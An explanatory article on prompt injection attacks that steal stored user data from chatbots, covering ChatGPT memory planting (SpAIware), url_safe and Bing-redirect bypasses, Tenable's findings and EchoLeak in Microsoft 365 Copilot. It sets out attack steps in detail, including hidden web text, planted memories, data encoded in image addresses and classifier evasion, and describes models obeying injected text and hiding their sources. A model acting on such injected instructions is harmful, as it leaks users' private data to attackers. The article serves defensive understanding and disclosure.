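# Prompt injection attacks that extract stored user data from chatbots, and how data retention raises the stakes

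## How chatbots store user data and how prompt injection reaches it

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot consists of a large language model and the software around it. The model takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. On its own, it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The surrounding software stores what users have typed and uploaded, connects to their other accounts, and adds some of that material to the model's input when a user asks a new question.

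The same model also reads text written by strangers when users ask it to summarise web pages, sort email or go through documents. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a language model follows as an instruction. If the instruction is to collect the user's stored data and send it out of the system to someone not entitled to it, the result is called exfiltration.

### What a chatbot keeps about its user

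ChatGPT can now draw on many sources of user data. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The sources vary somewhat by plan and region.

A saved memory is a note about the user that the chatbot stores and reads again in later conversations, for instance that she lives in Lyon or has a nut allergy. Users can ask the chatbot to save a memory, and ChatGPT also saves some without being asked. OpenAI stores memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation does not delete the memories saved from it. A connector lets the chatbot read or act in another account, such as email or file storage. Disconnecting it stops future access, but earlier conversations still contain any data the chatbot already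 retrieved.

Claude works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude files memories by topic as the user chats, and paying users can also have it search their earlier conversations. In this chat-history search, the model writes a query, and the software runs it and adds the matching passages to the current conversation.

By default, Anthropic's Claude stores no memories about health, religion or politics, and it never stores government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks. The ban on account numbers applies only to memory, so an ordinary chat in which someone typed one presumably stays in the history, where the search tool can find it.

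How much of this does the model actually see? Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, tried to find out in May 2025 by getting ChatGPT to print the material it had received about him. As he described in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog, the printout held:

  - a dated list of his saved memories
  - notes on how he liked his answers
  - summaries of subjects he had discussed over the previous year and more
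  - facts such as his name, city and profession
  - roughly his forty latest conversations, with every message he had typed and none of ChatGPT's replies
  - details of his device and habits, down to the size of his screen

Such printouts sometimes include made-up text, as Rehberger warned, so he checked the pattern on a second account. OpenAI has since changed the memory feature, but at the time of his test, an attacker would not have needed ChatGPT to look anything up, because the profile was already in the model's context before the user typed anything.

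### One stream of text

When a user sends a message, the software assembles a single long text for the model to continue. At the top stands the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions on how to behave. Saved memories and profile notes can go in with it, as they did in Rehberger's printout. Then comes the conversation so far, ending in the new message, and after that whatever the chatbot's tools bring back while it works: passages from old chats, the contents of a file, an email, a web page. "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," as the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, put it. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read.)

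Developers tag each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model to rank these sources. The model should give the system prompt priority over the user, and treat tool output, which includes web pages and emails, as information rather than instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on those labels. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then took text written in the style of a user and labelled it as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers rated this text as user speech at 76 to 88% on average and as tool output at no more than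 20%, which shows that the models were going by the text's style.

Attacks also succeeded more often when that confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a file, using the same command each time and changing only the framing around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as user speech to 70% when it registered most. The four models are of moderate size, so these percentages may not carry over to the systems behind ChatGPT or Claude, but the result gives a plausible mechanism for the weakness attackers had been exploiting for years.

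The telephone network once had the same problem, as Schneier (2024) describes in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked.

In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text to the database in a way that guarantees it will never run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions, so he thinks a complete fix may never come.

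It is still unclear whether he is right. Ye and colleagues treat the confusion as a fault in how models represent the source of a text, which better design or training might repair. Training has already helped. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses, and that the successful ones have come to resemble social engineering, in which an attacker gives people a believable reason to comply. But attackers can reword a failed attempt as often as they like, and in November 2026 *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) still traced successful injections to models' inability to follow the ranking of instructions perfectly.

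### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat himself, usually to extract something the developer wanted to hide, such as the system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a finding that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to having their system prompts extracted. Such a leak may embarrass the developer, but an attacker using his own account can generally reach only his own memories and mail.

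Indirect injection removes that limit because the hostile text arrives in content that the model reads on somebody else's behalf. The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person writing the prompt. Greshake's group showed that an outsider could plant instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and their own test applications.

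The paper classified the routes by which such text might arrive. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to find, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into copying and pasting it. He can also hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction to fetch a longer one. In an everyday example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve him for interview. None of these routes requires access to the victim's chat. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to put content where the agent will read it.

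Greshake and colleagues also foresaw the theft of user data. They described assistants following instructions in an email to look up personal information and email it out, and they noted that an injection might copy itself into a chatbot's memory and outlast the conversation. In early 2023, few chatbots had much memory or access to a user's email. By August 2025, the security firm Zenity had used invisible text in a Google Doc to make ChatGPT leak data through one of its connectors, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

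People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, complains that developers who confuse the two think the worst outcome is a chatbot reciting a recipe for napalm. They see that as the model maker's embarrassment, so they do nothing to protect the mailbox they have just connected to the chatbot.

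### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if one system combines three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that the attacker controls, and a way to communicate with the outside. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of data theft from AI agents, starts from the same three conditions and counts earlier private conversations among the secrets at risk. OpenAI uses a shorter version from traditional security engineering, in which the attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

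Take away any one condition and the theft fails. A chatbot with no memories, files or connectors may obey the hostile text, but beyond the current conversation it has nothing to hand over. If it reads only what its user has written, nobody else can tell it to hand anything over. And without a route to the outside, the model may well gather up the user's secrets and recite them, but they appear on the user's own screen and go no further. (Other harm remains possible. The same text could still make the chatbot give a false summary or delete a file.)

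Some of the three conditions are much harder for a provider to remove than others. Memory and connectors are designed to give the chatbot access to private data, and keeping out hostile text would mean blocking web pages and email from strangers. Willison considers the third condition, a way to send data out, generally the easiest to remove, and in his experience vendors who fix such a flaw usually do so by blocking that route. However, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use what it remembers to refine a web search, so a user's diet or location can shape a query about restaurants. Some stored data therefore leaves during normal use, and a ban on sending out any personal data would break the feature.

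### An attack in four steps

Suppose Marta uses a chatbot that has memory switched on and can read web pages. She is moving house and asks it to compare removal firms.

  1. The text arrives. One firm's page carries a passage that the attacker has addressed to AI assistants, in white letters on a white background. Marta would see nothing odd if she opened the page. The chatbot takes in the words whatever their colour.

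  2. The model obeys. The passage has entered the same stream as Marta's request, and it reads like a further part of the task. The model treats it as one.

  3. The model reads stored data. Marta's saved memories include her employer, the dates she will be away and a medicine she takes. If the software has already placed them in the prompt, the model has nothing to fetch. Otherwise it can run a search of her old chats or open a connected mailbox.

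  4. The data leaves in a web address. The model requests a page on the attacker's server, and the address it asks for has Marta's details written into it. The server need not return anything interesting. The attacker opens the log and reads them there.

Marta gets her comparison of removal firms, and it may be a perfectly good one.

The last step works because requesting a web address also sends that address to the website. Websites routinely record the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) ran a similar chain against the live ChatGPT with a fictitious birthday, and the date appeared in their server's log.

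Willison's conditions correspond to three steps in the attack: the malicious text arrives, the model reads stored data, and the data leaves. The attack also depends on the model obeying the injected instructions, a weakness that nobody has managed to train away entirely. Providers that cannot rely on the model to refuse every time have to block one of the other steps.

### Ways out, and what the victim has to do

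An outgoing channel is any chatbot action that can carry data to an outside server. The classic example is including an image in an answer, because the user's app requests the image from the server where it is stored as soon as the answer appears. A plain link usually sends a request only when someone clicks it. However, the security company PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends the same request without a click.

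An attacker can extract data through any tool that opens web pages, sends email, submits web forms or uploads files. Willison records a case from January 2026 in which a hostile email led the mail assistant Superhuman AI to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's Google Form. Coding assistants can also run terminal commands, some of which leak data just by looking up a website's name, because the lookup reaches a server that the attacker may run. Data can leak even when a tool is restricted to a list of approved sites. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes this problem in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose lists included domains of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where anyone, including an attacker, could rent space.

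Researchers also grade attacks by how much the victim has to do. A zero-click attack requires nothing beyond ordinary use. The standard example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in the case study *EchoLeak*, that let an attacker extract data by sending a single email. Marta's case is also zero-click, since asking a chatbot to read the web is ordinary use.

A one-click attack needs the victim to open a link. In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported one called Reprompt, which the security firm Varonis had found in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot and which Microsoft has since fixed. The link led to Microsoft's genuine site, so checking where it went would not have helped. It also contained the attacker's instruction, and opening it entered that instruction into Copilot as though the user had typed it. According to Varonis, the attacker could keep extracting data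 from the session after the victim had closed the chat.

### What injection cannot reach

All of these attacks work on reachable data, which is stored data that the model can read while it answers and that an injected instruction can therefore request. Marta's saved note about her medicine is an example. If her chatbot is ChatGPT and she deletes the note, ChatGPT can still read about the medicine in any past conversation, file or connected mailbox that mentions it, so she has to delete it there too. Once the deletions take effect, which can take some time, ChatGPT can no longer read about the medicine, so a hostile web page cannot extract it from ChatGPT. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

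That log is a back-end copy, a term that covers logs, backups, legal holds and training sets that the provider keeps but the model cannot read while it answers. An attacker cannot reach these copies through prompt injection. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems might obtain them, as might someone with a court order, and blocking the chatbot's outgoing channels would not prevent either.

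Training data can also leak, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this separately from the theft of stored memories. To extract training data, an attacker questions a model until it reproduces text it memorised during training. Prompt injection instead copies out notes that the software has just given the model, so the model need not have memorised anything.

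## ChatGPT's saved memories, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it that September to free users and most paying ones, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, as it does to search the web, and it may do so without being asked. Johann Rehberger saw that if a conversation contained a stranger's document, the stranger might be able to write a memory.

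### Planting a false memory

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes he tried in May 2024. When he had ChatGPT consult a Google Doc through a connector, it saved every bullet point as a separate memory and used them in the next conversation. An uploaded image containing instructions had the same effect. According to Techzine, the false facts he planted included that the user was 102 years old, believed the earth was flat and lived in the Matrix.

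Planting a memory through a web page took more work. ChatGPT read the page but saved nothing, and Rehberger at first suspected that OpenAI's software locked the memory tool once outside text had entered the chat, which would have fixed the problem. But when his page asked for a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT sometimes produced both, so the tool was not locked. He concluded that OpenAI was probably relying on a language model to disregard suspicious instructions, a protection that an attacker can get around by rewording them.

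A malicious document could also plant dozens of memories at once or delete all of the user's saved memories. The main sign of tampering was a small "Memory updated" notice above the answer.

### Safety issue or security flaw

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed with the label and wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning. Security includes protecting the integrity of data as well as its secrecy, and an outsider could alter a user's stored profile to influence every later conversation.

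Rehberger seems to have the better argument for calling the problem a security flaw. If a stranger could rewrite or wipe a customer's file at a bank by sending the bank a PDF, few people would hesitate to call it that. OpenAI's label still has some logic, because no data left ChatGPT in the May demonstrations and nobody broke into an account. The model followed text from the wrong source, and safety teams normally handle errors of that kind.

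The label also affected how the company responded. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's developers paid attention only when he opened a new ticket with a working demonstration of spyware.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of prompt injection and data theft even if they do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability. The attack has to work at least half the time, and the rules focus on agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, that act on the user's behalf. Rehberger's web page, which planted a memory only some of the time, might still not have qualified.

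### The check on outgoing addresses

To steal data, Rehberger also needed a way to send it out of ChatGPT, and he had known of one for a year. In April 2023 he had told OpenAI that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's data. OpenAI had no bug bounty then, and his emails got little response. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed in May 2023 with a setting that generally stopped browsers from loading such images, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

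In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a different method, called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT app sends the image's address to OpenAI's servers, which classify it as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the app does not load the image, and no request reaches the attacker. Willison (2023) found this "a bit weird", since OpenAI could simply have blocked all images from outside servers.

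Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes two weaknesses that Rehberger found in the new check on the day he noticed it. One was that some addresses on his own server still passed, for no reason he could see. He set up an address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed, enough to send out the word "hi" in two requests.

The other weakness was that each ChatGPT app had to request the check before loading an image, so OpenAI had to add it to every app separately. At first the web version had it but the iPhone app did not, and in 2024 OpenAI released its Android and macOS apps without it too.

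A related rule let ChatGPT open a web address only if that exact address appeared in the user's prompt. This was meant to stop an attacker from having ChatGPT build a new address that contained private data. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, got around the rule by hiding instructions in a long piece of code for the victim to paste into the chat. The instructions listed six addresses, one for each age band, and told ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. All six addresses were in the prompt and none contained personal data, but the attacker could tell the user's age band from which address ChatGPT requested.

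A choice among six addresses reveals only log₂ 6 bits of information at most, or about 2.6, but an attacker who can get the choice repeated can extract data of any length. OpenAI's rule relied on the assumptions that an address reveals only what is written in it and that any address in the user's prompt is there because the user wanted it.

Schwartzman's report was no more successful than Rehberger's earlier one. OpenAI's bug bounty programme classed it as not applicable. MITRE, the American organisation that catalogues software flaws, said it could not issue an identifier because ChatGPT is a web application that customers do not control. The IPA, a Japanese agency, pointed to OpenAI's terms of use, under which users are, roughly, responsible for both their input and the output.

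### SpAIware

In June 2024, Rehberger combined the two faults into an attack he called SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* documents it on the macOS app.

The victim asks ChatGPT to read a web page. Text on the page makes the model save an instruction as a memory, instead of a fact about the user. The instruction is to add an image to its answers from then on, with the latest messages written into the image's address. When the victim starts a new conversation, the software puts the saved memories into the prompt as usual, and the model follows the instruction. The app then requests the image from Rehberger's server, which logs both sides of the conversation. The image can be invisible, so the victim sees an ordinary chat.

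The attack stopped working in July, but Rehberger found a workaround. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September with version 1.2024.247. Rehberger presented his findings on 20 September at a security conference on Vancouver Island.

The fix closed the outgoing channel by stopping the macOS app from loading the images, but it left the memory fault in place. Rehberger stressed that a website or document could still add any content to a user's memory, and he advised people to review their saved memories regularly and delete any they did not recognise.

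TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* suggested that the flaw "might not be as bad as it sounds", because the web version already had the address check, url_safe, and users could turn memory off. This was reasonable for the attack demonstrated, but it relied on url_safe to make every planted memory safe, and Rehberger had seen that check leak data on its first day.

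### Why a planted memory is worse than a single theft

An ordinary injection takes what the model can read at that moment, but one that plants a memory can also take what the user writes in later conversations. Suppose the removal firm's page in the earlier example had planted a SpAIware-style memory in Marta's chatbot. She gets her comparison, deletes the conversation and never visits the page again. Two months later she asks about a blood test she had not yet taken when the attack happened, and the chatbot sends her question and its answer to the attacker.

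Deleting the original conversation did not remove the memory, and neither did cleaning up the firm's website. The user had to find and delete the memory itself, which stopped further data theft but did not recover what had already been taken.

Persistence also lets an attacker wait for information that the chatbot does not yet have. Schwartzman described an attack that uses two injections some weeks apart. The first plants a standing request to save any clue to the user's age, such as a remark about graduating from high school that day, and the second collects whatever the chatbot has saved.

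In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger went further and planted a memory that made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a page he controlled. He could then change what the victim's chatbot did without infecting it again. At the Black Hat conference, Greshake (2023) had listed this kind of remote control, and persistence through an infected memory, among the attacks to expect. *Radware's ZombieAgent*, a later attack on ChatGPT's connectors, likewise used a planted memory to steal data continuously.

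Some companies have since started using memory planting as a form of advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that also try to make the visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts aim to bias recommendations and do not steal data, and Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they changed an assistant's memory. Still, people outside security research are now exploiting the flaw that OpenAI had classified as a model safety issue.

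### A trusted domain that anyone could rent

Rehberger had stored the instructions for his remote-control demonstration on GitHub, a code-sharing site that url_safe allowed. ChatGPT could also have sent data to GitHub, but Rehberger could not have retrieved it, because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can read the server's logs. To extract data, he needed a site that url_safe allowed, that accepted data in an ordinary web request, and whose logs he could read.

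Rehberger found that the check approved all of windows.net, a domain that Microsoft uses for its Azure cloud service. Customers who rent storage from Azure get an address under that domain and can see a log of every request to their storage. The check therefore also approved the account that Rehberger had just opened.

Rehberger reported this bypass in October 2024. His *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red in August 2025, showed that it still worked. As his printout had shown, the prompt now included recent conversations, so a hostile PDF or web page could make the model copy out past chats immediately. SpAIware had collected only what the victim and ChatGPT wrote after the infection.

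He had asked OpenAI about a fix several times over the previous month without getting an update, so he published his findings but left out the wording of the injection. He named a second domain with the same problem, apache.org, and recommended that OpenAI publish its list of trusted domains and let business customers set their own.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for the user, in July 2025, it switched memory off because attackers might use prompt injection to steal saved memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also gives test results for the model without its other protections. In attacks based on scenarios from earlier security testing, the agent resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts to steal data it would first have had to fetch. With memory on, the successful attacks could also have taken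 saved memories.

### Tenable's seven flaws

Around August 2025, OpenAI changed url_safe, which stopped Rehberger's attacks. In November, the security company Tenable published seven flaws and techniques, most of which it had found on the older GPT-4o model. Tenable's *HackedGPT* is mostly about getting past a partition that OpenAI had put between web pages and user data.

According to Tenable, ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, rather than reading them itself. SearchGPT readily followed injected instructions but had no access to the user's memories or conversation. However, its answer went back into the conversation, where ChatGPT read it.

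| Flaw | What it gave an attacker | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on trusted sites | Instructions reach SearchGPT through a blog's comment section | Asked for a summary of the page |
| Poisoned search results | Instructions reach SearchGPT through a site it finds by searching | Asked a question |
| Prompt inside a link | The attacker's prompt runs in ChatGPT | Opened the link |
| Trusted Bing redirects | Data gets past url_safe | Nothing more |
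| Conversation injection | SearchGPT's answer contains instructions that ChatGPT follows | Sent another message |
| Hidden text | A display bug keeps those instructions off the screen | Nothing more |
| Memory injection | SearchGPT's answer makes ChatGPT save a lasting instruction | Nothing more |

OpenAI had separated SearchGPT from ChatGPT, the model that could read private data, but text still passed between them. Conversation injection and memory injection were the techniques that reached this data, because they carried the attacker's instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT. ChatGPT treated SearchGPT's text as its own earlier words, which Tenable described as ChatGPT "prompt-injecting itself".

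The attack then sent the data out through Bing's links. Links in Bing's search results lead first to a bing.com address, which forwards the visitor to the site. The check always approved bing.com, so any site that Bing had indexed, including an attacker's, had an approved address. Bing's forwarding links cannot be altered to carry stolen data, so Tenable had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send "Hello", ChatGPT loaded five images in order, one for each letter, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. This method extended Rehberger's trick from December 2023 to the complete alphabet.

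Tenable combined these techniques into four attacks. In the clearest example of theft, the user asks for a summary of a blog post with a malicious comment under it. SearchGPT returns the summary with hidden instructions at the end. When the user sends another message, ChatGPT rereads the conversation, follows the instructions and sends out private information letter by letter. Another version plants a memory that makes ChatGPT do this with every response in every later conversation. Of the other two attacks, one puts a phishing link into a summary and the other alters the answer to an innocent question.

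Tenable calls the search-results flaw "0-click" because the victim only has to ask ChatGPT about something. The comment attack is also zero-click in the sense used here, since asking for a summary and then asking a follow-up question is ordinary use. The search demonstration only changed the answer the user saw. To steal data, an attacker would have had to combine it with one of the other techniques, which Tenable's account suggests was possible.

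The company confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. It demonstrated the comment, phishing and search attacks on that model, but demonstrated the lasting memory attack only on GPT-4o.

### Which flaws OpenAI fixed

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) gives the timeline for the clearest case, the one-click link. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and by the end of the month OpenAI said every user had the fix. On 6 May Tenable found that the attack still worked. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said it had improved the address check and added protections against links that submit a prompt automatically.

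The other advisories record less progress. Tenable reported the Bing bypass on 10 December 2024, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists the flaw as unresolved after repeated unanswered requests for updates, the last in March 2025. The search-results flaw was also unfixed when Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) appeared on 24 March. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, whose timeline ends that same month, lists memory injection as unpatched. According to that advisory, OpenAI's support staff repeatedly referred Tenable to the bug bounty page before someone confirmed that Tenable had been writing to the right address.

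In January 2026, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI's crawler builds without access to users' conversations. This replaced a check of whether the site was trustworthy, and OpenAI gave redirects as one reason why lists of trusted sites fail. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. A new address on Rehberger's Azure account, with a user's chat history at the end, would not be in the index, so ChatGPT would not load it automatically.

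If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another route or asks the user. OpenAI says the user sees "the information that would be transmitted" and decides whether to send it. ChatGPT requests confirmation of every link to sites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue their pages.

In principle, Schwartzman's multiple-choice method can still get past this check, because it needs only addresses that are already public. Rehberger points out that any fair-sized blog has enough indexed pages to assign one to each letter and digit. He proposes that ChatGPT refuse to open the same address twice in a session. This would make long texts much harder to extract, though a few bits could still leak. He considers the new check a significant improvement, provided that every OpenAI team includes it in its product, since the company had already shipped two apps without the previous check.

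## Microsoft 365 Copilot: from EchoLeak to SearchLeak

In most of the attacks on ChatGPT, the victim led the chatbot to the hostile text by asking about a web page, uploading a document or opening a link. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations, routinely searches its user's mailbox, so anyone who knows an employee's address can deliver the text by email. News reports often confuse it with the consumer version of Copilot, which is a separate product.

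### How a stranger's email gets into the prompt

When an employee asks a question, Copilot first looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's office software access to an organisation's data. According to Microsoft, Copilot then adds emails, chats and documents to the question and sends the combined text to a language model. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

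Microsoft explains that Copilot's index finds material by meaning as well as by exact words. Such systems usually convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They convert the question the same way and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest. A question about time off can therefore bring up a document that only mentions annual leave.

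Copilot retrieves only what its user has permission to see. This stops one employee from reading another's salary file, but it doesn't block a stranger's email, because the employee who received it has permission to read it. If Marta asks Copilot at work about a project's budget, a confidential spreadsheet and an outsider's message may both match her question, and Copilot gives the model both in the same stream of text.

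### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of Microsoft's protections. It worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if she had never opened it.

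An email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long email presented as guidance on many routine matters, such as taking on new staff and managing leave. Ravia's team did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the email as though the instructions were meant for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Such emails are hard for any classifier to catch because people send each other instructions at work all day. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training classifiers.

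The instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in front of it and write it into a web address. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter missed a less common form of link in Markdown, the notation chatbots use to format text. In this form, the address is written separately from the words the user sees. At this point Aim had a one-click attack, since Copilot's answer could show a link that sent the data when the victim clicked it.

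Images written in the same uncommon form also got past the filter, and a browser loads an image without a click. The remaining protection was the content security policy on Copilot's page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. An attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had an address that would fetch any other web address included in the request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in it.

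Aim had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Unlike the Teams relay, which required no action from the victim, the SharePoint relay worked only if she accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so Copilot did not list it among its sources. According to the case study *EchoLeak*, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

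The attack could extract anything in the model's context, including the whole conversation; the emails, files and Teams chats that Copilot had retrieved; and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The data an attacker received therefore depended partly on what the victim had asked. A question about a merger would have brought the merger documents into the same context as the hostile email.

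Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. He argues that a precise name will help people build precise defences. Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term, because models have never been able to take account of where their text came from.

Willison is right about the cause, but Aim's attack went further than most earlier demonstrations because Copilot fetched the attacker's email by itself. In those demonstrations, the user had to point the chatbot at the attacker's page or file. The case study goes too far in calling EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, because SpAIware had done that to ChatGPT's macOS app in 2024.

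### The check that would have broken the chain

A link filter that recognised both forms of Markdown link would have stopped EchoLeak. The clickable link and the image both used the less common form, so the filter would have removed them before the stolen data reached the browser. A stricter image policy would have blocked only the automatic version of the attack, and the victim could still have clicked the link.

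*EchoLeak*, by contrast, rates several defences as able to prevent the zero-click theft, including a strict content security policy, a list of permitted addresses and human approval before Copilot uses outside content. It rates restrictions on the format of answers as ineffective against images that load automatically. This is hard to reconcile with Ravia's account, in which Copilot already removed ordinary images and missed only the uncommon form. The ratings are theoretical, since the case study relied on public information and involved no experiments.

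The case study also discusses keeping outside email away from internal documents. If Copilot never used messages from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, the hostile email would not be in the prompt. But then Copilot could not tell an employee whether a new supplier's quote fits the department's budget, which is the sort of question people buy it to answer.

Microsoft took a narrower approach. According to the case study, Copilot now removes uncommon links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some answers.

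### Dates, exploitation and severity

Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring of 2025 and completed it in May. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Customers would have had trouble checking this because a victim would have seen little sign of an attack.

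EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE had refused an identifier for Schwartzman's attack on ChatGPT because customers do not control that service. Customers do not control Copilot's servers either, but Microsoft issues identifiers for its own products, including cloud services.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability catalogue, both judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft judged that the harm extended beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

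### From a shared document to a lasting memory

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect injection. They included tools to detect attacks, a technique called Spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart for the model, and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". This blocking works only on methods Microsoft knows about, and by October Johann Rehberger had found another method.

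Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes Rehberger's attack, which began with a Word document that the attacker shared with the victim. In the demonstration, the victim opened the document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot search the mailbox for a particular email and send its contents to Rehberger's server. EchoLeak took data that was already in the model's context, but this attack made Copilot search for what the attacker wanted. The attack could reach any email, Teams message or document that the victim could open.

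The attack sent the data out through a new feature that displayed web pages inside the chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary images there but had a looser policy on fonts, which web pages also load. Rehberger reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026 (CVE-2026-24299).

Microsoft 365 Copilot had also gained a memory feature in 2025, which was on by default. Rehberger used a document to plant a memory that made Copilot send out passwords and codes the user typed in later conversations, much as SpAIware had done in ChatGPT. Microsoft reported fixing this part in December 2025. An organisation would have struggled to notice the planted memory because, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log.

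Rehberger argues on Embrace The Red that the content security policy is generally a poor barrier for Copilot. The list of permitted sites is long and varies with the application in which Copilot runs. Some entries contained what looked like Microsoft employees' user names, perhaps added for testing. Rehberger recommends checking addresses against a public index, as OpenAI and Google do. As far as he knew, Copilot had no such check.

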